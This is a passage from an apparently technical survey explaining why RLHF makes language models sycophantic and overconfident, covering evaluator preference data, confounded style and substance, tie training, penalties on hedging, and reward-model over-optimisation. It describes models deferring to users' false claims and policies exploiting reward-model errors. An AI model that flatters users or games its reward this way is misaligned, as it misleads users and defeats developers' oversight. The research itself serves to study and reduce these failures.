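Here a is an agreeing answer and c a correcting one, each drawn at random from the reference policy's answers of that kind. P is the share of evaluators who would make the choice, so B is the average log-odds that evaluators prefer the agreeing answer. If evaluators' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data, B equals the reward gap exactly. In that case, the covariance result of the previous section implies that weak optimisation will increase deference on that prompt if B is positive.

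B averages log-odds rather than win rates, so a few lopsided pairs can outweigh many close ones. Suppose that corrections win 60% of comparisons against nine-tenths of the agreeing answers, but only 1% against the remaining tenth. Corrections then win 54% of the mixed comparisons overall, so a developer who counted votes would conclude that evaluators prefer to see users corrected. But the average log-odds for agreement are 0.9 × (−0.41) + 0.1 × 4.60, or about +0.09, so the reward gap favours agreement. The opposite can also happen, with agreement winning most votes but receiving a lower average reward.

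The influence of lopsided pairs makes B hard to measure. In many preference datasets each pair has a single vote, which can't show whether a larger group would have split 60–40 or 99–1. The reward model has to estimate the split from similar pairs, and its estimate may be wrong.

The equality also fails when evaluators' preferences do not fit on a single scale. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with two agreeing answers and two corrections. Evaluators usually prefer an agreeing answer to one correction, that correction to the other, and the other correction to the agreeing answer. No set of scores can reproduce these circular preferences. In the example, B is +0.32, but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07, so it favours correction.

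They also prove a limit on how far the reward gap can fall short of B. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted model misses the true ones by an average of 2 percentage points, the shortfall is at most 0.22. The gap is therefore guaranteed to be positive if B is above 0.22, which corresponds to a preference of about 56–44. Evaluators' preferences for agreement may well be weaker than that, in which case their direction alone does not determine which kind of answer a reward model with these errors will favour.

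### Agreeing and correcting answers under real reward models

The theory leaves open how often reward models favour agreement in practice. Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The prompts were mostly factual questions with added pressure from the user, who either suggested an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenged one the assistant had already given.

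For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones by instructing the same model either to support the user's stance or to put accuracy first. The agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This proportion was slightly higher for challenges than for suggestions, and similar for all three reward models. Within this small range of sizes, then, a bigger reward model did not make the problem less common. This fits the view that models learn what evaluators prefer, since a reward model that copies the same preferences more accurately should favour agreement just as much.

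The researchers then checked whether the sign of the gap predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by sign and applied best-of-N to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model whose only fine-tuning was supervised. As N increased, the share of deferential answers rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction.

This test is less demanding than it may seem, because the same reward model determined the sign and selected the answers. Movement in the wrong direction would have been surprising. The test does establish that a gap measured on answers written to order carries over to answers that a different model gives spontaneously. The researchers also compared the Llama model with a version trained with reinforcement learning, and found the trained version more deferential across all prompts combined. That result is harder to predict, since only a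 minority of prompts had a positive gap. The overall change also depends on the size of each gap and on how often the model deferred at the start, which the sign test doesn't account for.

Two features of the design may have inflated the 30 to 40%. The instruction to agree also told the model never to acknowledge that the user might be wrong, so the agreeing answers probably differed in tone as well as content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect a preference for encouraging or assertive prose, which they did not control for. Also, not every prompt contained an error to correct. One of those printed in full asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

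The experiment also measured only the reward models, not the people whose choices trained them. If evaluators had chosen between the same answers, comparing their B with the reward gap on each prompt would have shown how accurately the reward models copied their preferences. Without those choices, the claim that the tilt came from evaluators rests on the theory and on evidence from other data, such as the regression by Sharma and colleagues.

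### Pleasing the user or sharing the mistake

Evaluators may choose an answer that agrees with the user because they share the user's mistaken belief, or because they think agreeing is kinder, even though they don't believe the answer. Both reasons produce the same label but need different remedies. Evaluators who look up the facts will stop choosing such answers by mistake, but may still choose them out of kindness.

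The crowdworkers in the misconceptions experiment did not hold the false beliefs attributed to the users, so they had little reason to feel flattered. They chose more agreeing answers as the misconceptions got harder, which suggests that they shared the error or that the answer persuaded them. Participants in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues had more reason to feel flattered, because they were reading praise of their own conduct, but they frequently described the affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They seem to have thought that the model had judged correctly, not that it was humouring them. When people ask whether they behaved well, their wish for support may be impossible to distinguish from a mistaken belief that they did.

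If shared error matters, so does who labels the answers. Suppose one person in five holds some misconception, and everyone votes for the answer that matches their own belief. Independent evaluators will choose the answer that agrees with the misconception 20% of the time, while people who asked the question because they held the misconception will choose it every time. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that RLHF produces more deference when people label answers to their own prompts, which they call author-coupled labelling, than when somebody else does. They do not test the conjecture.

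A direct test would have both groups label the same answers to the same prompts, then train a reward model on each group's labels. The available evidence is less direct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed three sets of human comparisons, using an AI grader to judge whether the claim in each user's message was valid and how far each answer validated it. The grader matched human labels about 92% of the time. Each margin in the table is the percentage of comparisons won by the more agreeable answer minus the percentage won by the less agreeable one.

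| Comparisons | More agreeable answer won | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer won | Margin on valid factual claims | Margin on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare models' answers to their own questions. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the hh-rlhf crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. Overall, Arena voters favoured agreeable answers slightly less than the crowdworkers did, which doesn't support the conjecture. But when the prompt made an invalid claim about morals or personal relationships, Arena voters favoured agreeable answers far more than the crowdworkers did, as the conjecture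 predicts. Community Alignment recruited evaluators from five countries to study differences in values. These evaluators had almost no overall preference for or against agreeable answers, and slightly disfavoured agreement with invalid claims of this kind. The three datasets also differ in their users, their instructions, the claims in their prompts and the models that wrote the answers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of judging answers to one's own prompts.

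The *Science* experiments are weak evidence in the other direction. Affirmation raised quality ratings less when people discussed a real dispute (0.46 points on a seven-point scale) than when they imagined someone else's dispute as their own (0.64 and 0.90 points). But this comparison is again inconclusive, because the imagined disputes came with a single written reply and the real ones with a whole conversation. The click-based reward for GPT-4o was also a form of self-labelling, but OpenAI published no comparison with independent evaluators.

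Evaluators' circumstances, as well as their beliefs, could affect which answers they prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label for long periods under stress may come to reward different answers, such as those that offer immediate, strong emotional validation. They model the probability of a choice as an average over evaluators' states. If people make a third of their judgements in a state in which validating answers win 70% of the time, and the rest in a state with no preference, validating answers will win about 57% of the time overall. Collecting more labels under the same conditions will only make the estimate of that 57% more precise. Checks of agreement between evaluators may miss the problem because colleagues share working conditions.

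Evaluators would have this preference but would not endorse it when they felt better, and it need not involve the user's beliefs. It would therefore complicate the idea that a faithful reward model has learned what people want. This is still a hypothesis. To test it, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five predictions and an audit of public models. They note that most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation, and much less comes from ranking answers.

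### How much of deference evaluators' preferences explain

One objection to this view is that most of the evidence points towards a preference for correction. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested did not favour agreement on 60 to 70% of prompts, and crowdworkers in the misconceptions experiment usually chose the explained correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreeable answers in all three of their datasets, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a true fact. They conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators generally like agreement.

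Optimisation can enlarge even a weak preference, which answers part of this objection. Leaving out ties, the near-even split in Community Alignment, 15.8 to 14.3, corresponds to log-odds of 0.10. If the reward had a gap of that size, optimisation at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of an agreeable answer by 2.7. A gap matching the split in Chatbot Arena would multiply them by 37. These figures are rough, because win rates can misstate the average log-odds and agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways.

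The claim that agreement wins mainly where it is appropriate describes hh-rlhf fairly well but Chatbot Arena less well. In Chatbot Arena, agreement wins by a larger margin for invalid claims about morals and relationships than for valid claims about facts. The *Science* experiments covered similar subjects, with people judging advice about their own conduct. Evaluators' preferences look like a strong explanation of deference on these subjects and a weaker one where the user is wrong about a fact.

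Even so, part of the objection remains serious. If the reward favours correction on most prompts, optimisation should make a model less deferential on most of them, and preferences alone can't explain a model that gives way to almost any challenge, as Claude 1.3 did. Sharma and colleagues found deference already present when the reinforcement learning of Claude 2 began, so earlier training had contributed. The view is therefore defensible only in a narrower form than Shapira and colleagues suggest, which is that evaluators' preferences produce deference on some kinds of prompt, with some groups of evaluators and some weightings of the reward.

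Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest that deference could arise without any evaluator wanting it. Users are often right, and when they are, evaluators have good reason to choose the answer that agrees with them. A reward model trained on many such comparisons may learn to reward agreement itself, because nothing in the comparisons distinguishes agreeing with the user from being correct. It would then also reward agreement with false claims. They did not test this by training a reward model on the data.

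## The view that comparisons do not separate style from substance: the case of decisiveness

A reward model could come to favour decisiveness, or agreement with users, without any evaluator wanting it to. Decisiveness means stating an answer firmly and without hedges, however likely it is to be right. Evaluators may care only about substance, meaning whether an answer is correct and useful. But if the better answers also tend to be firmer, the evaluators' choices are consistent with a preference for correctness, for firmness, or for any mixture of the two. Comparisons are confounded when style and substance vary together in this way.

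This view and the view that models learn what evaluators prefer make different predictions. If evaluators prefer a style, a reward model that predicts their preferences more accurately will still reward it. If the comparisons merely fail to separate style from substance, using comparisons that do separate them should remove the reward for the style without any change in evaluators' preferences.

### One set of choices, many reward models

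Suppose every comparison in a dataset sets a correct, firm answer against a wrong, hedged one, and the correct answer wins 90% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model adds w_c to an answer's score if it is correct and w_f if it is firm. The Bradley-Terry model then requires:

σ(w_c + w_f) = 0.9, so w_c + w_f = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

Any two weights with this sum fit the data equally well. They make very different predictions about answers that the dataset does not contain:

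| Weight on correctness | Weight on firmness | Right and firm beats wrong and hedged | Wrong and firm beats right and hedged | Effect of β = 0.5 on the odds of firm over hedged, among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 10% | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 90% | 50% | multiplied by 9 |
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 90% | multiplied by 81 |
| 3.3 | −1.1 | 90% | 1% | divided by 9 |

The last row describes evaluators who actively dislike firmness but care so much about correctness that they choose the firm answer anyway.

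If both weights start at zero, ordinary training produces the even split in the second row, because the winner leads by the same amount on both features in every comparison and both weights therefore receive the same updates. With this split, a firm wrong answer scores 1.1 higher than a hedged wrong answer, and optimisation at β = 0.5 multiplies its probability relative to the hedged one by nine.

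A real reward model has billions of weights, and the split depends on how strongly the language model it is built on already represents each feature. If that model represents firmness twice as strongly as correctness, the same training gives firmness four-fifths of the total, or about 1.8. A stronger representation of firmness seems plausible for factual questions, because a phrase such as "I'm not certain" is visible in the text, whereas judging correctness requires knowledge, such as that Port Vila is the capital of Vanuatu.

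A million more comparisons of the same kind would make the estimate of the 90% more precise but would not change the split. Lamparth and colleagues point out more generally that many reward functions explain the same preference data, whatever the sample size, so an irrelevant feature can look exactly like a relevant one.

Comparisons between firm, wrong answers and hedged, right ones would show how much evaluators value firmness relative to correctness. Evaluators who want only correctness would choose the firm, wrong answer 10% of the time, and evaluators who value the two equally would choose it 50% of the time. Twenty such comparisons would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart. This assumes that the evaluators can recognise the right answer. If they can't, their choices may show a preference for firmness that they would not endorse.

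### When the data are only partly confounded

Real datasets contain some firm errors and some hedged truths, so the two weights are not entirely free. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, asked whether enough data would then bring the weight on style down to zero. They analysed DPO for a simple policy that scores answers by a weighted sum of features, and they assumed that differences in score stay small. Let Δc be the winner's advantage over the loser in substance, and Δs its advantage in style. With one feature of each kind, their solution makes the weight on style proportional to:

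E[Δc²] · E[Δs] − E[Δc · Δs] · E[Δc]

Each term describes a way style can gain weight. In what Moya and colleagues call mean bias, winners have more of the style on average, so the style predicts the winner directly. In correlation leakage, differences in style go along with differences in substance, and training gives style some of the weight that belongs to substance. Leakage can occur even if winners have no more of the style on average. Both terms depend on the source of the data, not its size. Moya and colleagues conclude that style will "generically" receive some weight, and that more data from the same source won't remove it.

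The word "generically" excludes an important case, in which the two terms cancel because winners are firmer by exactly the amount that their better substance predicts. This happens if evaluators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, evaluators give style no weight, and the reward model can detect everything about the substance that they respond to. The reward model's weight on style then falls to zero with unlimited data. A reward model will therefore keep favouring a style, even with unlimited data, only if the style carries information about evaluators' choices beyond what the model can infer from the substance it detects. Partial confounding alone does not guarantee this.

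A reward model can learn to favour firm answers even when the evaluators don't care about tone, if it is worse than they are at recognising correct answers. Suppose the evaluators choose the correct answer 90% of the time, whatever its tone, and the correct answer is the firm one in 80% of pairs. If the reward model cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, it can learn only that firm answers win 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of comparisons. It will score them 1.05 higher, which at β = 0.5 multiplies their odds by about eight.

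Moya and colleagues' experiments show that when the confounding is severe, the effect can persist even with much more training data. They trained a small neural network on artificial data and tested it on pairs in which the style pointed to the worse option. It chose correctly only about 25% of the time. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, their companion post on the forum LessWrong, reports that this figure stayed the same as the training set grew from 2,000 comparisons to 128,000.

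They also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in the training data. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time when this correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it and 64% when they reversed it. However, firmness is unlikely to track correctness nearly as closely in ordinary preference data.

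In this theory, reliance on style does harm only if the relationship between style and substance changes after training. Moya and colleagues consider changes in the situations a model meets once it is in use. In RLHF, the optimisation itself can change the relationship, because the policy can learn to write firmly without learning to be right more often.

### Training on ties

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of answers with equal substance but different styles, and picking the winner of each pair at random. The training method does not change.

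In the worked example, a tie could be between two wrong answers, one firm and one hedged. A reward model that scores the firm answer 1.1 higher gives it a 75% chance of winning. When the random label favours the firm answer, training widens the gap by an amount proportional to 0.25, the prediction error. When the label favours the hedged answer, training narrows the gap by an amount proportional to 0.75. The two labels are equally common, so the gap shrinks until it reaches zero, where the two adjustments are equal. The weight on correctness then has to rise to 2.2 to keep fitting the original comparisons.

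In the simplest version of the theory, the size of the effect depends on the share of ties and on how much the tied answers differ in style. If the mean squared difference in style is five times as large in ties as in ordinary comparisons, making a quarter of the dataset ties should cut the weight on style to at most 38% of its former size. In the hotel task, adding ties raised accuracy from 74% to 83% when the pattern was removed and from 64% to 87% when it was reversed. Ordinary accuracy stayed at 92%. Ties between hotels that differed little in the irrelevant details raised accuracy only to 77% when the pattern was reversed, so the improvement did not come from the extra data alone.

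*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* compares ties with what it calls aimed preferences, in which the better answer has less of the unwanted style, such as a hedged, right answer preferred to a firm, wrong one. Each aimed pair reduces the weight on style more than a tie does. But developers can build aimed pairs only for styles they have already identified, and too many of them can push the weight below zero, so that the model avoids the style. Ties reduce the weight on any style that differs between the two answers, including styles nobody has thought of.

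Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, asked which ties are worth including. Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both answers the same score, so they first trained a model on ordinary comparisons and then kept the ties whose scores differed most. They tested this on the hotel task and on a second task, in which the safer of two answers always won and usually contained more emojis. When the pattern was reversed at test time, 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy on the hotel task, against 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. On the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones.

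The researchers made these ties with a program that changed only the irrelevant details. Ties between natural answers would be less reliable, and selecting pairs with very different scores could make them worse, since one answer may score much higher because it really is better. *Selective Tie Learning* leaves open the problem of how to construct reliable ties. A reader of the LessWrong post raised the related concern that judges may be able to tell only whether an answer looks good. The post's authors agreed that ties cannot take a model beyond the most careful judgement available. For example, evaluators who don't know the capital of Vanuatu cannot certify that two answers about it are equally good.

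*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made models worse at translation and summarisation. Versions of DPO that treat a tie as a separate outcome avoided this loss.

The meaning of a tie also depends on who declares it. If evaluators say that two answers are equally good, the tie is evidence about what they want. If a developer rewrites an answer in a firmer tone and assigns the label at random, the tie reflects the developer's decision that tone should not count. That decision is easy to defend for emojis but harder for hedges, which can give the user accurate information about how far to trust the answer.

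### How reward models score doubt

There is good evidence that reward models penalise doubt, but much of it does not show why. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the reward model scored openings that stopped before any answer, such as "I think it's". Its low scores for doubt were therefore a response to the wording itself and could not have depended on whether an answer was right.

The penalty looks much larger than the evaluators' own dislike of doubt, which led them to choose hedged texts only 8% less often than emphatic ones. The test may account for part of the difference, because an opening with no answer is unlike anything in the training data.

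Zhou and colleagues interpret the evaluators' choices as a human bias against uncertainty. But the evaluators were comparing different texts, not two versions of the same text, so the hedged texts may also have been worse in substance. This confounding can mislead researchers who study the data as well as a reward model trained on it.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* avoids this problem for reward models by holding the answer fixed. Leng and colleagues took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and made two versions of each answer that differed only in a stated confidence, such as "Confidence: 9". One version had a confidence from 7 to 10 and the other from 0 to 3. The reward models favoured the high-confidence version whether the answer was originally the better or the worse of its pair. Preference datasets rarely include confidence scores like these,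 so the reward models probably did not learn this from direct examples. They may have generalised from a preference for firm wording, or the underlying language models may already have associated high ratings with good things.

Leng and colleagues then retrained a reward model on pairs that gave the same answer with different levels of confidence. They labelled the high-confidence version as better if people had chosen the answer, and the low-confidence version as better if people had rejected it. Labelling the two versions as tied would only have taught the reward model to ignore the style. A fixed bonus for firmness encourages the policy to be firm about everything, and with no bonus the policy hedges as often as before. If firmness instead brings a bonus on right answers and an equal penalty on wrong ones, it raises the expected reward only when the answer is more likely right than wrong.

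On the question set CommonsenseQA, a policy trained with the corrected reward model had an average gap of 0.121 between stated confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.173 for ordinary RLHF. Accuracy was about the same, at 77% and 76%. The corrected labels still depended on which answer people had preferred rather than which was true, so they would not help with errors that the evaluators had missed.

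The same experiments complicate the claim that RLHF makes models overconfident, because a model can state higher confidence without becoming more overconfident. Leng and colleagues found that models stated higher confidence after RLHF, and describe calibration as getting worse. But for their Llama 3 model, ordinary RLHF narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in 9 of 12 tests, often because the model also became more accurate. For their Mistral model, the gap widened in 5 of the 6 tests that asked for direct answers, though by less than 0.02 each time.

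More recent reward models still penalise doubt. All five that *One Bias After Another* tested in 2026 scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged, which is the opposite of what a user would want. Yet when Lamparth and colleagues used one of the five in an experiment, ordinary RLHF left the policy's expressed confidence at its starting level, and confidence rose only when they added a penalty on length. The policy had already been through earlier rounds of chat training, so it may have had few hedges left to lose. Even so, the result shows that training with a reward model that penalises doubt does not always make a policy more decisive.

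### Where reward models part from people

To show that confounding is to blame, researchers need to know what people prefer when only the style differs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports this evidence for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. It did not cover decisiveness, but the same method would suit it well.

For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to have more of the feature while changing as little else as possible. Rewriting can change an answer in unintended ways, so they had the model rewrite the result again to remove the feature, and compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. The researchers compared these judgements with the scores of four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters,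 all trained on the same public collection of comparisons.

The reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. For jargon and vagueness they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance. Some disagreement is inevitable, because a different three people could easily have produced a different majority. But such noise would not favour one side, and the reward models' choices had an average correlation of +0.36 with the presence of the features, compared with −0.12 for people's choices.

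The researchers then looked for the source in 2,500 of the training comparisons. Evaluators had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers used it. But people liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs, where little else differed. Confounding should produce this pattern. Jargon probably accompanied something that evaluators valued, such as expertise, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon.

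The other features fit the explanation less well. Evaluators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time in the training data, and people liked lists in the rewritten pairs about as often as the reward models did. The simpler explanation, that the reward models learned what people prefer, therefore holds for lists. Vagueness is harder to explain either way. The reward models strongly favoured vague answers, but people's choices had about the same correlation with vagueness in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, so the training comparisons do not seem to contain a misleading pattern like the one found for jargon. The reward models may have been responding to something the researchers did not measure, such as the number of topics an answer mentions.

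Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models with extra comparisons. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. After training on these pairs, the reward models disagreed with people on 32.5% of the test pairs, down from 39.4%, and their scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and by 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length.

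Disagreement rose slightly for lists, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. Before the correction, the reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often. The new comparisons always counted the feature against an answer, so the reward models came to favour both less often than people did. The LessWrong post predicts this overshoot from aimed preferences. It also shows why developers should measure what people want before they remove a style from the reward.

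### Whether hedging deserves a penalty

One objection to treating decisiveness as mere style is that hedged answers are more often wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of public chat models, 53% of emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of hedged ones. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports a similar difference in recent models that hedged without being asked to: 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. Favouring the unhedged answer is therefore a sensible policy for an evaluator or reward model that cannot check the facts.

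These figures also roughly indicate how large the penalty should be. Suppose evaluators always choose the right answer when exactly one of the two is right, and otherwise choose at random. The unhedged answer then wins a share of comparisons equal to one half plus half the difference in accuracy between unhedged and hedged answers. With the error rates in *Wrong with Confidence*, that share is 62%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.49. Zhou and colleagues' figures, with emphatic answers in place of unhedged ones, give 61% and a gap of 0.43.

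The evaluators in Zhou and colleagues' preference data avoided hedged texts by a smaller margin than this, so their apparent bias against doubt could be just a reasonable response to worse answers. The comparison is loose, though, because the texts included summaries and advice as well as factual answers. The reward model's gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings is harder to defend, because it is about twelve times what the difference in accuracy would justify.

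The objection also applies only where the reward model has no better evidence about the answer. Once the model can identify "Port Vila" as correct, a hedge in front of it adds no evidence about correctness. The hedge might still incur a small penalty, since users may reasonably prefer a right answer without needless doubt, but the right answer should score higher than a wrong one. *One Bias After Another* found that accuracy dropped when correct answers contained a hedge, which shows that the penalty often outweighs what a reward model can detect about correctness.

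Hedges are a weak sign that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. If we pick a right and a wrong answer at random and guess that the more hedged one is wrong, tossing a coin for ties, we are correct 56% of the time. Models also hedged wrong answers to ambiguous questions about as often as wrong answers to clear ones, even though an ambiguous question forces them to guess what the user meant.

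Optimisation can remove whatever information hedges carry. The rates in *Wrong with Confidence* imply that about 44% of all attempted answers were wrong, and that 33% were both wrong and unhedged. A policy that deleted its hedges would receive the full reward for firmness on every answer it changed. It would still be wrong about 44% of the time, but every wrong answer would now sound sure. The reward model would still reward firmness as much as before, because it learned how much to reward it from answers in which hedges carried information.

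## The view that strong optimisation finds errors in any learned reward

The reward model relied on a link between firmness and correctness, and a policy that drops its hedges breaks that link. On a more general view, something like this will happen with any learned reward, because every reward model scores some answers wrongly and a policy trained hard enough will eventually write those answers. Better data can delay this but not prevent it.

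The result is over-optimisation, in which the reward score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. This can happen even if evaluators don't like the style the policy ends up with, and even if that style never appeared in the comparisons. The view also predicts that correcting one error will only lead the policy to another, whereas a good enough set of comparisons would end the problem if confounded comparisons were its only cause.

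A theoretical argument supports the claim that strong optimisation finds errors in any learned reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) cites a 2022 result by Joar Skalse and colleagues on "unhackable" rewards, which no policy can increase at the expense of the true reward. A learned reward is unhackable only if it equals the true reward up to scaling, and in practice none does. But the result covers every possible policy, so it doesn't establish whether training will reach a bad one, or how soon. Most of the disagreement is about those two questions.

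### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as optimisation gets stronger. Having people judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and defined its scores as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, flattened and fell.

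One of their prompts asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The small model's favourite among 10 answers was "A sponge". Its favourite among 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which it scored at 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model gave the tornado −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. (Among 30,000 answers the winner was about potholes, and the gold model preferred that to the sponge, so it was no perfect judge either.)

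Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores followed two simple formulas:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the reference policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it. The constants a and b, which Gao and colleagues call α and β, depend on the reward model; a sets how much the policy gains, and b sets how fast that gain erodes. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-N gain peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to about 147 draws. The gain falls to 0.95 at 1,000 draws, where d is 2.43, and to 0.66 at 60,000 draws. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

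Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so the gains from optimising against them declined more slowly. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with methods like DPO, which don't use a separate reward model.

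### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if developers retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons in k rounds of equal length:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the peak is k times as far from the reference policy as before, and k times as high. This is a large benefit, but the curve still turns down after the peak. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

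They had less success in describing the effect of a larger dataset. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and beyond that more data helped, but no clean formula emerged. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one. It proves that no policy trained on M comparisons can gain more true reward than:

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

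Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward among answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Taking p as 1 for simplicity, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million allow 5.4σ, so a thousandfold increase in data raises the limit by 38%. The formula also suggests letting K grow only with the logarithm of M, since moving the policy further brings no more gain and may lower the true reward.

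The proof assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so judging one answer reveals nothing about any other. But real reward models are useful because they generalise from one answer to another, so the experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, but growth proportional to M fitted badly. No people took part, and the tests used best-of-N and reweighted samples instead of training a policy.

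Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes a check Anthropic has used that needs no gold model. Researchers split the comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, then trained the policy against one reward model and scored it with both. If the two scores drift apart, the policy is exploiting mistakes that only one reward model makes. The check would not reveal mistakes that both make, such as rewarding flattery because all the evaluators like it.

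### Why the true reward falls

Even large errors in a reward model can make optimisation inefficient without making it harmful. Suppose the model's score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that expected quality then rises linearly with the score, at a rate of Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). If the variances are equal, each one-point gain in score raises expected quality by half a point.

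Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for training with a KL penalty. If quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty lets the true reward grow without bound. The falling curves in Gao and colleagues' experiments must then come from errors that have heavy tails or depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the more likely explanation, because the reward models they examined appeared to have light tails.

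A small dependence of the error on quality can be enough, as one of their examples shows. Quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but for answers between −1 and 1 it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model is unbiased. Yet answers scoring above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, and those scoring above 3 average only 0.34. Without the noise, answers scoring above 3 would average 3.3. Excellent answers are rare, and at a high threshold they are outnumbered by mediocre answers whose scores the noise has raised.

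Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy can then write answers so long that this is no longer true. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. This is the same error as in the firmness example, except that the relationship is misleading outside the range of the training data instead of within it.

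### When the KL penalty protects

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference policy, whether or not they used a KL penalty, so the penalty only stopped the policy earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty may not even do that, since a policy can collect enormous rewards while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays small. Kwa and colleagues show that the policy's true quality may then be no better than the reference policy's. Capping the reward prevents this, but causes problems where real outcomes are extreme. For example, a capped reward would remove a stock-trading agent's incentive to avoid a ruinous loss.

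Laidlaw and colleagues offer a guarantee based on a different measure of distance. They require the learned reward to have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward among the reference policy's answers. For chat models, their theorem then says:

(gain in true reward) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [(gain in learned reward) / σ_learned − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The two σ's are standard deviations among the reference policy's answers. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) − 1 over the trained policy's answers. It grows much faster than KL divergence when the trained policy writes something the reference policy almost never would. The trained policy must also give zero probability to anything the reference policy can't write. Language models meet this condition almost automatically.

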